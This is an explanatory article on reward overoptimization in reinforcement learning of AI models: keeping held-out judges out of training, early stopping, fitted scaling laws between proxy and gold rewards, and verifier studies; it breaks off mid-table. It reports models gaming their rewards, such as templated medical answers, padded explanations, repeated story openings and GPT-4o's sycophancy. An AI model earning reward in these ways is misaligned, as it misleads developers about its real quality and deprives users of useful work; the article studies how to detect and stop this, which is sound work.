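# Keeping independent reward measures out of training and using them as monitors and stopping signals

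## What it means to keep a reward out of training

Developers improve many AI systems by reinforcement learning. The system produces outputs, a scoring rule gives each output a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The scoring rule is almost always an imperfect stand-in for what the developers want, and during long training the score can keep rising while the outputs get worse. One defence is to leave a second measure out of the reward, check it at intervals, and stop training when it starts to fall. A *held-out check* is any reward, judge or detector that people read during or after training but that contributes nothing to the system's updates.

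In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used one judge's grades as the reward and kept a second judge out of training. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model with eight billion parameters, on medical questions. Each question came with a rubric of about 30 weighted criteria, and the reward was the weighted share that gpt-4o-mini, an inexpensive language model, marked as met. Every 20 training steps, the model also answered 1,000 new questions from HealthBench-Hard, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, and both judges graded the same answers. The second judge was claude-sonnet-4-6, a stronger model from a different developer that cost twenty times as much.

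Both scores rose for roughly 240 steps. The stronger judge's score then peaked at 31.2% and declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap widened from 29 points to 44. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which met criteria about structure but added little medical content. This is *reward hacking*, behaviour that earns reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

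The stronger judge also makes errors, so Yang and colleagues base their argument on the shape of the gap, not its size. A judge that is too strict by a fixed amount has a lower curve throughout, but that cannot make the curve fall while the other judge's rises. Errors that change as the answers change could do that, so the researchers also compared the two judges criterion by criterion. At step 600, the training judge gave credit that the stronger judge withheld on 41.5% of the criteria, and the reverse happened on 2.5%. This is not conclusive alone, but together with the templates it makes hacking the more likely explanation. The curve comes from one training run, although the score fell further in a parallel run on science questions, to 22 points below its peak.

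### Policies and proxies

The model in training is the *policy*, a rule that turns inputs into outputs or actions. The Chinese developer DeepSeek describes a typical training loop in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its account of a model trained to reason. At each step the system takes 32 questions and samples 16 answers to each from the policy. A scorer gives every answer a reward r. The algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), then compares each answer with the other answers to the same question:

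A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage A more probable and answers with a negative A less probable. The reward r is the only measure of quality in the loop, so if an answer with a wrong diagnosis and a tidy summary scores higher than the other fifteen in its group, the update makes that answer more probable.

For mathematics and code, DeepSeek took r from a *verifier*, a program or model that decides whether an output meets a stated criterion. The verifier matched the final answer or ran test cases. No program can decide whether a reply is helpful, so DeepSeek trained a *reward model*, a model that scores outputs, on 66,000 pairs of replies that another language model had ranked. Both kinds of score are proxies, because test cases miss some inputs and a reward model only approximates the preferences in its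 data. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on training from human feedback, holds that even a nearly perfect reward model is at best correlated with how useful the trained model is. The score that training maximizes is therefore called the *proxy reward*. The *gold reward* is the better measure that an experimenter treats as the truth and does not train on, though it may come from nothing more than a more expensive language model.

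In one DeepSeek training run, the helpfulness reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell. The company then used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final training stage. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the work, reports that the model's Codeforces rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029 over that stage. The stage also included rewards for correct reasoning, so the figure does not show how much the limit contributed.

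### Overoptimization and distance

*Overoptimization* means raising the proxy reward past the point where the gold reward stops rising or starts to fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a narrower definition, counting only the regime in which more proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. The wider definition also includes the plateau, where further training doesn't raise the gold reward.

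*Critical-State RL* (2026) gives a toy model in which it is easy to compute when the true reward starts to fall. The proxy reward is 1 − e^(−θ), where θ measures how far training has gone, and the true reward is the proxy minus a hidden penalty of 0.15θ. As θ increases, the proxy grows at a shrinking rate of e^(−θ), while the penalty grows at a constant rate of 0.15. The true reward peaks where the two rates are equal, at θ = −ln 0.15, or about 1.9. In the simulation, it reaches 0.565 around step 10 and falls to 0.449 by step 60, when the proxy has risen to 0.969. The constant rate is an assumption of the toy model, and real penalties may not grow so steadily.

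Training steps are a poor unit for comparing runs, because one step can change a model a little or a lot. Researchers often use the *KL divergence* from the starting policy instead:

KL = average, over outputs y drawn from the trained policy, of ln [ P_trained(y) / P_start(y) ]

This distance is measured in nats. A policy that now gives only half of the answers it used to give, in the same proportions as before, has moved ln 2, or about 0.7 nats. One that now gives only a type of answer it used to give once in a thousand tries has moved about 6.9 nats. The measure also applies to *best-of-n*, in which a developer draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The model stays the same, but the selected outputs come from a shifted distribution. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) plots gold reward against this distance for both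 training and best-of-n, and most later work on the subject starts from its curves.

Many training algorithms, DeepSeek's among them, subtract a penalty for KL divergence so that the policy stays near a reference model. No particular distance is safe in general, however. *Better Call Reward* (2026) followed a language model in training on legal questions and found damage after very little movement:

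| Training step | KL divergence | Proxy reward | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 0.500 |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 0.440 |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 0.333 |

Each accuracy was measured on 84 questions, so its standard error is about five points. The drop between steps 15 and 30 could be noise, but the fall from 42 correct answers to 28 is harder to explain that way. On 320 questions at the end of the run, the model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and got only 4 right that it had previously answered incorrectly. Its answers were also 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

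### The procedure

The developer first chooses the training reward, usually based on cost, because this reward has to score every sample at every step. Yang and colleagues say they trained on the cheap judge for this reason.

The checks have to differ from the training reward in a way that helps detect the failures the developer fears, and having many checks doesn't guarantee this. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that endorsed nearly anything a user told it, and withdrew the update three days later. Its training had included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's account, which Lambert reviews in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, offline benchmarks looked good, users in A/B tests preferred the new version, expert testers remarked that it felt off, and no evaluation tracked sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what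 they want to hear. Thumbs-up ratings and A/B preferences both record what pleases a user in the moment, so their agreement was little evidence that the update was good. A sycophancy test would have been a *monitor*, a held-out check for one kind of bad behaviour.

During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called *checkpoints*, and scores each one on the training reward and the checks, using prompts kept out of training. Detecting small changes in these scores takes many prompts. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about small training runs, describes a comparison whose ranking changed when the set grew from 36 samples to 500. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about eight points with 36 samples and about two with 500. In the medical run, the stronger judge's score averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, three points below its peak, a decline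 too small to detect with 36 prompts.

When the scores diverge, the developer stops training or returns to a checkpoint from before the split. This is *early stopping*. The rule needs some patience, since a single low reading may be noise. *Critical-State RL* tested such a rule on its toy model, using noisy readings and a patience of four. Applied to the true reward, the rule stopped at step 9.2 on average and reached 0.560 of a possible 0.565. Applied to the proxy, it stopped at step 19.0 and still reached 0.547, because the toy model's proxy flattens out soon after the peak. Most of the loss in the toy model comes from never stopping. In the medical run, stopping on the training judge's score would have worked less well, because that score kept climbing long after the stronger judge's had begun to fall.

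In that run, stopping at the step-240 checkpoint would have worked about as well as changing the reward. Yang and colleagues also tried removing a random part of the rubric at each training step, which mostly slowed the later decline. The best checkpoints across their runs scored between 30.6% and 31.5%, compared with 31.2% for the plain run.

The procedure ends with a check that nobody has read until the choice of model is final.

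### Three uses of a measure

That last step is needed because developers can use a measure to update the model, to decide when to stop training or which checkpoint to keep, or for a single final test. How they use it determines how far anyone can trust its score afterwards.

A reward used to update a model's weights comes under heavy optimization pressure. DeepSeek's first reasoning model trained for 10,400 steps with 512 scored answers each, so more than five million scores fed into its weights. A measure optimized that heavily soon stops being evidence of what it was meant to measure.

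Using a held-out measure to select a checkpoint puts far less pressure on that measure than training on it. Yang and colleagues had about 30 readings of the stronger judge over 600 steps, and choosing one checkpoint among 30 can pass at most about five bits of information from the judge to the final model. Developers routinely use held-out measures this way. *ReDiF* (2025), which trains fast image generators, uses a held-out measure of image quality to decide how long to train, because after a certain epoch the reward stays high or keeps rising while quality stops improving. By Lambert's account, the team behind the open model Olmo 3 released a checkpoint with higher scores in mathematics, code and reasoning over others that did best on chat benchmarks judged by a language model.

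But selecting on a measure still makes it slightly less reliable, because the highest of 30 noisy readings is on average too high. *RSI-Opt* (2026) shows the problem in a system of agents that revise their own written procedures for training other models. Over successive checkpoints, the score on the tasks used for revision rose from 10.48 to 11.49, 13.91 and 14.33. On held-out machine-learning tasks, the scores were 8.71, 9.75, 7.51 and 8.23, which makes the second checkpoint look best. *RSI-Opt* points out that if that checkpoint were chosen because of these scores, measuring how good it is would require another, untouched set of tasks.

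### Overfitting and overoptimization

In ordinary machine learning, a *validation set* is data that a developer withholds from training and uses to decide when to stop. *BuggyMLE* (2026), which trains agents to repair faulty machine-learning code, similarly keeps the checkpoint with the highest score on held-out tasks. That score eventually declined in all three of its training regimes, in one during an extension past step 150 and in another sharply after step 400.

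A validation set guards against overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training examples, by applying the same measure to new data. In overoptimization, as Lambert explains, the training and validation scores measure different things. The policy gets better at earning the proxy reward on both old and new prompts, but the proxy no longer tracks the goal. Scoring more validation prompts with the same reward will not reveal this divergence.

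Scoring the policy with the training reward on fresh prompts can distinguish overfitting from a problem with the reward. If that score falls, the policy has overfitted. If it doesn't fall but a different measure does, the problem is in the reward. The medical run is an example of the second case, since gpt-4o-mini's score kept rising on questions the model had never trained on.

### What "independent" can mean

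A check that differs from the training reward only in its data catches the fewest errors. Lambert describes a 2022 Anthropic experiment in which researchers split a set of human preferences in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, and used only one of the models for reinforcement learning. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the training reward model stopped carrying over to the held-out model. The held-out model exposes errors that come from how the comparisons happened to be split. If the people who made the comparisons all favoured long answers, both models would favour them too, and their scores would agree.

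Another option is a judge from a different model family, meaning a different developer's line of models. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a study of image models that show clothes on a person, rescored its results with such a judge because related judges may share errors. How much this helps depends on how differently the two families were trained, and models from different families may still be trained in similar ways.

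The check can also use different criteria from the training reward. *MEND* (2026) trained an image generator using a reward model that predicts how attractive a picture is. In 200 updates the attractiveness score rose from 5.2 to 9.7, while the scores from every other evaluator collapsed, including one for how well the picture matches its text prompt. When the same method used PickScore, a model of people's preferences between images, as the reward, the other scores mostly levelled off or kept rising slowly over 200 updates. The effect on the other scores therefore depended on the choice of reward as well as the amount of training. When the criteria differ, a fall in the check is harder to interpret, because it may reflect a trade-off that the developer would accept.

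The medical run combined all of these differences, but its design partly separates their effects. The new questions and the physicians' criteria were not enough to expose the problem, because the training judge's score rose when it applied the same criteria to the same questions. The score fell only under the other judge, which was both stronger and from another family, so the run does not show which of those two differences mattered.

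## Measuring the gap between a proxy reward and a gold reward

In the medical run, a gap opened between two judges' scores, but one curve cannot show what determines when such a gap opens. Finding out requires gold scores for many reward models at many distances from the starting policy, and human raters are too expensive to provide that many. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used a large reward model in place of the raters.

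### A gold model that labels the data

The gold model had six billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained language models to follow instructions. Gao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers to the same prompt and marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They produced 100,000 comparisons, held back 10% for testing, and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

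They then optimized a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy using two separate methods, best-of-n and PPO (proximal policy optimization). PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. The gold model scored outputs throughout optimization, but it influenced the policy only through the comparisons that had trained the proxy.

In this setup the gold score is correct by definition, so any gap comes from what the proxy failed to learn, not from inconsistent raters. The researchers shifted all scores so that the starting policy averages zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one. A gold reward of 0.5 therefore means a gain of half a standard deviation over the starting policy's average.

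### How far best-of-n moves

For best-of-n, they calculated the KL divergence from n alone:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula comes from ranking every possible output under the proxy with a number u, spread evenly between 0 and 1. A single draw has density 1 on that interval, while the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of ln(n·u^(n−1)) over the selected outputs, which is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. For the highest of n draws, ln u averages −1/n, so the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

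Ten samples give a distance of 1.4 nats, a thousand give 5.9 and sixty thousand give 10.0. The distance grows slowly because each further nat requires almost three times as many samples.

The derivation treats every output as distinct. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is in general only an upper bound, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound another way. Suppose a model has only two outputs, each with probability one half. Selection can at most make the better one certain, which is a distance of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, yet the formula gives 5.9 at n = 1,000. According to Beirami and colleagues, the formula is nearly exact when n² times the probability of the likeliest output is far below 1. Paragraph-length answers usually meet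 that condition, but one-word answers may not, in which case plots against the formula's distance would be stretched to the right.

### Two fitted laws

Gao and colleagues found that gold reward follows simple curves when they measure distance as d = √KL:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gold reward. The coefficient α describes how quickly R rises at first, and β describes how quickly the gain diminishes. Each combination of proxy and method has its own fitted values of α and β.

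The best-of-n curve is a parabola, R = αd − βd². Its slope is α − 2βd, so gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), with a value of α²/(4β). The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance of the peak and four times its KL divergence. The table shows these quantities for invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| KL divergence (nats) | Samples n | d | Gold reward R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
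| 4 | about 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 9 | about 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 16 | about 24 million | 4 | 0 |

With these numbers, a developer gets the best results from about 150 samples per prompt, and picking from 22,000 is no better than picking from six.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β. It reaches zero at d = exp(α/β − 1), where R peaks at βd. The gain falls to zero at d = exp(α/β), where the KL divergence is 7.4 times its value at the peak. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, gold reward peaks at R = 1.36 when the KL divergence is 7.4 nats, and the gain is zero again at 55 nats.

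Both curves are fairly flat around their peaks, so a stopping rule that relies on noisy readings can miss the peak by a factor of two in KL divergence and lose little of the gain. In the best-of-n example, stopping at 2 nats keeps 91% of the best gain and stopping at 8 nats keeps 83%. Under the reinforcement learning law, stopping at half the peak's KL divergence keeps 95% and stopping at twice keeps 92%, for any values of α and β.

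Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law after seeing data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats). When they extended the experiment to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), the law predicted the new gold scores well. They chose the reinforcement learning form after seeing all the data, so it has weaker support. It also cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. Both forms imply that gold reward eventually falls, so neither can describe a run in which it levels off for good.

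The researchers found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores. For best-of-n, a straight line in d looked right but extrapolated badly.

The laws describe averages over many prompts. On a single prompt, overoptimization can seem to appear and then disappear. For example, one test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the proxy selected "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it selected a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 samples, it selected a sentence about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55.

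### What moves the peak

Larger proxies were harder to exploit. As the proxy grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, β fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted every size. Since the peak lies at exp(α/β − 1), a small change in β moves it a long way. In the invented example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20 nats and raises the best gold reward from 1.36 to 1.79. A small error in estimating β would therefore make the predicted stopping point very wrong, which is a reason to measure gold reward during the run even when a fitted law is available.

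More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and repeating the same data made little difference. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693 on the test comparisons. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686, four passes over the same 2,000 gave 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

The size of the policy mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. They compared only these two sizes, and later results on other algorithms are mixed.

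They also trained policies with KL penalties of different strengths. At any given distance from the initial policy, the gold reward was the same whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle at a shorter distance, which the researchers compare to early stopping. The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given distance, which widened the gap. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds, a KL penalty does not replace a held-out check, because somebody still has to choose the penalty's strength and the proxy reward does not show where the gold reward peaks.

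KL distances are only comparable within one method. Reinforcement learning moved much further in KL divergence than best-of-n before reaching the same gold reward, and also before gold reward fell again. When the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

Developers can also use the reinforcement learning law to estimate how much fresh labels would raise the gold reward. Suppose they divide a run into k equal stages and train a new reward model on new comparisons for each stage. If α and β stay the same and the stages' distances add up to d, the final gold reward is higher by βd ln k. At the peak of the invented example, using four stages instead of one would raise it from 1.36 to 3.24. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they expect it to fail once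 the stages become very short.

### Why noise alone does not explain the fall

A natural first guess is that the proxy equals the gold reward plus random noise, and that optimization ends up selecting for lucky noise. Gao and colleagues worked out what this would look like. If gold reward and noise are independent and normally distributed, the expected gold reward of an output with a given proxy score is:

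expected gold = average gold + (proxy − average proxy) × Var(gold) / [Var(gold) + Var(noise)]

If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the gold reward, the fraction is 0.8. An output that scores 2 points above average on the proxy then has an expected gold reward 1.6 points above average. More noise shrinks the fraction, but it stays positive. Noise of this kind therefore makes the proxy overstate gains in gold reward, but the expected gold reward still always rises with the proxy score.

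The conclusion depends on very large errors being rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) compared light-tailed errors, whose extreme values are about as rare as in a normal distribution, with heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values are much more common. They modelled optimization as keeping only outputs whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, then raised the threshold. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, the average true value of the remaining outputs rises without limit, provided that the true value has no upper limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, nearly all the remaining outputs pass the threshold because of a very large error, and their average true value falls back to that of the starting policy.

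So heavy-tailed noise can make average quality rise and then fall. Under this model, it cannot push the average below its starting level, because a good output needs a smaller boost from noise than a bad one to pass any threshold. If optimization leaves outputs worse than they were before training, independent noise alone does not explain the decline.

Kwa and colleagues then examined the score distributions of two open reward models. One model's scores on 30,000 random strings of text were close to normally distributed. The other's were close to normal on 16,000 samples from a chat model and ambiguous on random strings. They also searched for inputs with extreme scores. Using the highest-scoring one in 1% of answers would have added over 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. These results suggest that the two models' errors have light tails too, but the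 evidence is indirect because nobody observes the errors themselves.

Gao and colleagues think the fall has a different cause, which is that optimization moves the policy's outputs away from the kind of text the proxy was trained on. Suppose longer answers are always better in the training comparisons. The proxy learns to reward length, which works until the policy writes answers longer than any in the data and the extra length no longer helps. The proxy's error is then systematic and grows as the policy moves further from the data. They interpret α as reflecting noise and β as reflecting this drift, but they ran no experiment to separate the two. They also caution that the laws may not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate their reward models, an ability they did not expect the tested models to have.

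### The same shape without a reward model

Some training methods skip the reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the policy directly on the comparisons, making preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods to train models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. Their gold reward was the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to a reference summary.

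Quality again rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. The formula d(α − β ln d) fitted this pattern well, but a parabola in d fitted about equally well. Many runs with a wide KL budget peaked in quality after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, unlike in the earlier comparison of policy sizes.

Rafailov and colleagues also checked whether the training statistics could have served as a warning. With DPO, the training loss and the policy's accuracy in ranking the comparisons had little or no relation to the quality of its summaries, so a developer without GPT-4's judgments would have had no sign of when to stop.

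### How many comparisons a distance needs

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias of MIT propose one. They ask how much KL divergence a reward model can support if it has learned from M comparisons. In their model of the problem, responses have independent, normally distributed gold rewards with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. The gain Δ of any policy that moves at most K nats is then limited:

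Δ ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The term with M comes from counting the responses in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and provide no information about any others. On average, no more than 2pM of them are relevant to the prompt. The best of N draws from a normal distribution lies about σ√(2 ln N) above the mean, so even a policy that picks the best response in the data can't gain more than that. Moving further from the starting policy doesn't help, because the data contain nothing to guide the move.

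The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons support 2.3 more nats. The formula is less helpful for setting a budget from scratch, because p is a stylized quantity with no measured value. With 300,000 comparisons, ln(pM) is 12.6 if every response is relevant to every prompt and 5.7 if one in a thousand is.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest average gold reward that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in ln M did almost as well, at 99.0%. Returns therefore clearly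 diminish very fast, but the evidence for the square root comes mainly from the two larger proxies, where statistical tests favoured it. The pattern also held when label noise reversed a third of the preferences, though the fit was looser.

Postponing overoptimization thus takes many more labels. If p were 1, five hundred times as many comparisons would raise the ceiling by less than 40%. The bound describes a ceiling but doesn't predict that gold reward will fall beyond it. Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted existing samples instead of training a policy, so their budget still needs to be tested in reinforcement learning.

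### Judges that write their verdicts

The reward models discussed so far output a number. Many developers now use generative reward models, which are language models that compare two answers and state which is better, sometimes after writing out their reasoning. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied them in creative writing. Their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of Reddit stories labelled by readers' votes, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. It labelled the training data for smaller judges, which served as the reward. At each step, the policy wrote two stories for a prompt, the small judge picked one, and a DPO update trained the policy on that choice.

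The researchers measured story quality with Elo, the rating system used for chess players, and kept a separate set of ratings for each judge. In one run, the policy and the training judge, which reasons before giving its verdict, each had 4 billion parameters. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating rose from 1,808 to 1,972 under the training judge but fell from 803 to 502 under the gold judge. These ratings imply that the training judge would pick a story from step 460 over one from step 320 about 72% of the time, while the gold judge would pick the earlier story about 85% of the time.

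The size of that fall is uncertain. The rating of 803 was the highest of 47 readings, so it was probably somewhat inflated by chance, and the gold rating was still 577 ten steps before the end. The direction is much harder to explain by chance. Policy size also mattered. With judges of this kind, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, the 4-billion policy around step 320 and the two smaller ones near the end of training. Larger policies may peak earlier because they find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but the runs do not establish this.

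Judges that reason before giving a verdict were more accurate than verdict-only judges on a fixed set of human-written stories at every size, but they usually did worse as rewards. Verdict-only judges led to a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons, and their policies lost an average of 60 points between peak and end, compared with 130 for policies trained against reasoning judges. Even within one reasoning judge's training, a checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy made a better reward than a later one with 82.3%. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of stories does little to predict how well it will rate the new kinds of stories that a policy produces while optimizing against it.

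The comparison is in serious doubt, however, because the gold judge may share the preferences of the judges that came out ahead. Like them, it gives verdicts without reasoning, and it belongs to the same model family. When Raychev and colleagues had a different, larger model compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the story from the model trained under a verdict-only judge 42 times, close to an even split. They also found that, in one verdict-only run, 94% of the stories from the checkpoint with the highest gold rating began with the same line, a repetition that a judge comparing one pair of stories at a time cannot detect.

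### When the gold model is itself a proxy

Those repeated opening lines raise the general objection that the gold reward in all of these experiments comes from another model, which may be wrong on the very outputs that optimization produces. A falling gold score might mean that the gold model scores unfamiliar text inaccurately, not that the text is worse. A rising score might reflect weaknesses that the gold and proxy models share, which is plausible when the proxy has learned from the gold model's labels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. They cite, as an example, a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

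In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) answer the objection with a task whose true reward a program can compute. The task concerns authorization policies, which are sets of rules that allow or block an action by a piece of software. Each request has ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the target domain, with 124,416 possible combinations. The program tabulates the decision for every combination and can then find each minimal set of features that determines the decision regardless of the other features.

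A language model with 4 billion parameters has to explain a decision by citing the features behind it. The true reward combines precision (the share of cited features that matter) with recall (the share of a set of features sufficient to settle the decision that the explanation cites). If three features settle the decision and the explanation cites those three and five others, recall is 1, precision is 3/8 and the combined score is about 0.55.

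The researchers then built flawed verifiers like those developers use in practice. One checks only whether the stated decision is right. A "sufficiency" verifier checks whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision, so it gives the padded explanation full marks. Others ignore precision, misread some citations at random, or confuse similar features. Before training, the researchers measured each verifier's *selection error*, the probability that it picks the worse of two explanations. Random guessing gives a selection error of 0.5.

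They trained the same model for 150 steps against each verifier while the program recorded the true reward, which started at 0.731. Where the table gives two numbers, they are the results of two runs.

| Verifier used as the reward | Selection error before training | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Confuses similar features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Ignores precision | 0.132 | 0.692 |
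| Misreads 15% of features | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Decision only | 0.504 | 0.714 |

In the first sufficiency run, the verifier's score ended at 0.940 on 96 test cases, while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The explanations became padded, with the average number of cited features rising from 6.0 to 7.5 in this run and to 8.6 in the second. The true reward's drop from its starting level was a little over two standard errors in the first run and over three in the second. Training the same model on the exact reward brought it to an average of 0.871, so the loss relative to that result is about 0.2. The familiar divergence between proxy and true reward can therefore occur even when the true reward doesn't depend on any model's judgment.

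The decision-only verifier did less damage than its selection error would suggest, because it soon stopped producing updates. Nearly every answer stated the right decision and earned full marks, so in 137 of 150 steps the answers in a group had equal rewards and the update was zero. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore multiply selection error by the share of steps that produced an update. They also separate optimistic verifiers, which score explanations too high on average, from pessimistic ones, which score them too low. In their original experiments, an optimistic verifier did 2.3 times as much damage as a pessimistic one with the same product of selection error and update share. Their explanation is that an optimistic verifier rewards some bad behaviour that the policy can learn, while a pessimistic one mostly withholds credit for good behaviour.

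Selection error also helps to explain a surprising result. At the start, a language-model verifier gave scores well above the true reward, 0.884 against 0.731, and the researchers informally expected the policy to exploit it. The trained model instead reached a true reward of 0.865, about as good as a model trained on the exact reward. After the training runs, the researchers tested this verifier on controlled explanations and found that its selection error was only 0.090 and its scores were slightly too low on average. A verifier's ranking errors matter more to training than how high its scores are overall.

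Repeating the experiments supported the direction of these results more than their size. On a second software implementation, with two models and several training settings, the sufficiency verifier did damage in all ten runs, and in seven the damage exceeded two standard errors. But the damage ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiments, and five planned attempts to explain the difference failed. By measuring a verifier in advance, a developer can therefore predict the kind of trouble to expect but not yet the amount.

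The answer to the objection is also limited to one narrow task, and an exact score measures only what its designers chose to compute. Arunkumar and colleagues also tested the models on real authorization policies that none of them had seen. The model trained on the sufficiency verifier had the highest combined score, 0.779, against 0.740 and 0.745 for those trained on the exact reward, though the differences were within the margin of error. That model still cited nearly every feature, but more of the features mattered in the real policies, so padding lowered its combined score only slightly. The padding was visible only in its precision, which tied for the lowest at 0.702.

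## When to stop in small simulated environments

In the authorization task, a program could compute the true reward, but there was no way to predict from the setup where that reward would peak. In environments with at most a few hundred states, researchers can calculate the true reward of any policy and prove results about the path training takes. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses such environments to derive a stopping rule with a guarantee. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

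### Policies as points, rewards as directions

At each step in these environments, the agent is in one of a finite number of states and picks one of a finite number of actions. It receives a reward that depends on both, then moves to another state with fixed probabilities. A reward t steps ahead has weight γ^t, where γ is a discount factor such as 0.9, so later rewards count for less.

The *occupancy measure* of a policy lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with the same discount:

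η(s, a) = sum over t of γ^t × P(state s and action a at step t)

If a policy is certain to take action a in state s at steps 0 and 2 and never does so again, η(s, a) is 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. The policy's expected total reward is then a weighted sum:

J = sum over all s and a of η(s, a) × R(s, a)

J is linear in a policy's occupancy measure, although it depends on the policy's action probabilities in a complicated way. One can therefore treat each policy as a point and each reward function as a direction, with J rising at a constant rate as the point moves in that direction.

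The achievable points form a *convex polytope*, a flat-sided shape without dents. Its corners correspond to policies that always take the same action in a given state. With two states and two actions, the polytope is a polygon with at most four corners.

Some differences between reward functions don't affect how they rank policies. Adding 1 to every reward, for example, adds the same amount to every policy's total. Karwowski and colleagues remove these differences by projecting each reward onto the directions in which policies can move, then measure the angle between the projections, called the *projected angle*. It is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

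### Why the true reward turns down

A policy that starts inside the polytope and climbs the proxy by the steepest route moves straight in the proxy's direction. If the true reward's direction is less than 90° away, the true reward also rises. Eventually the policy reaches a wall, because no policy can visit every rewarding state arbitrarily often. It then moves along the wall in whichever direction still gains the most proxy reward. That direction is further from the proxy's and can be more than 90° from the true reward's, in which case the true reward falls.

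Picture a polygon on a map, with the proxy pointing due north. The policy heads north until it meets a wall that runs 30° west of north. It follows this wall to a corner, where a second wall runs 60° west of north up to the polygon's northernmost point. The true reward lies 40° from the proxy, either to the east or to the west. With both rewards scaled to length one, the gains per unit of distance are:

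| Stretch of the path | Proxy gain | True gain, if true reward is to the east | True gain, if it is to the west |
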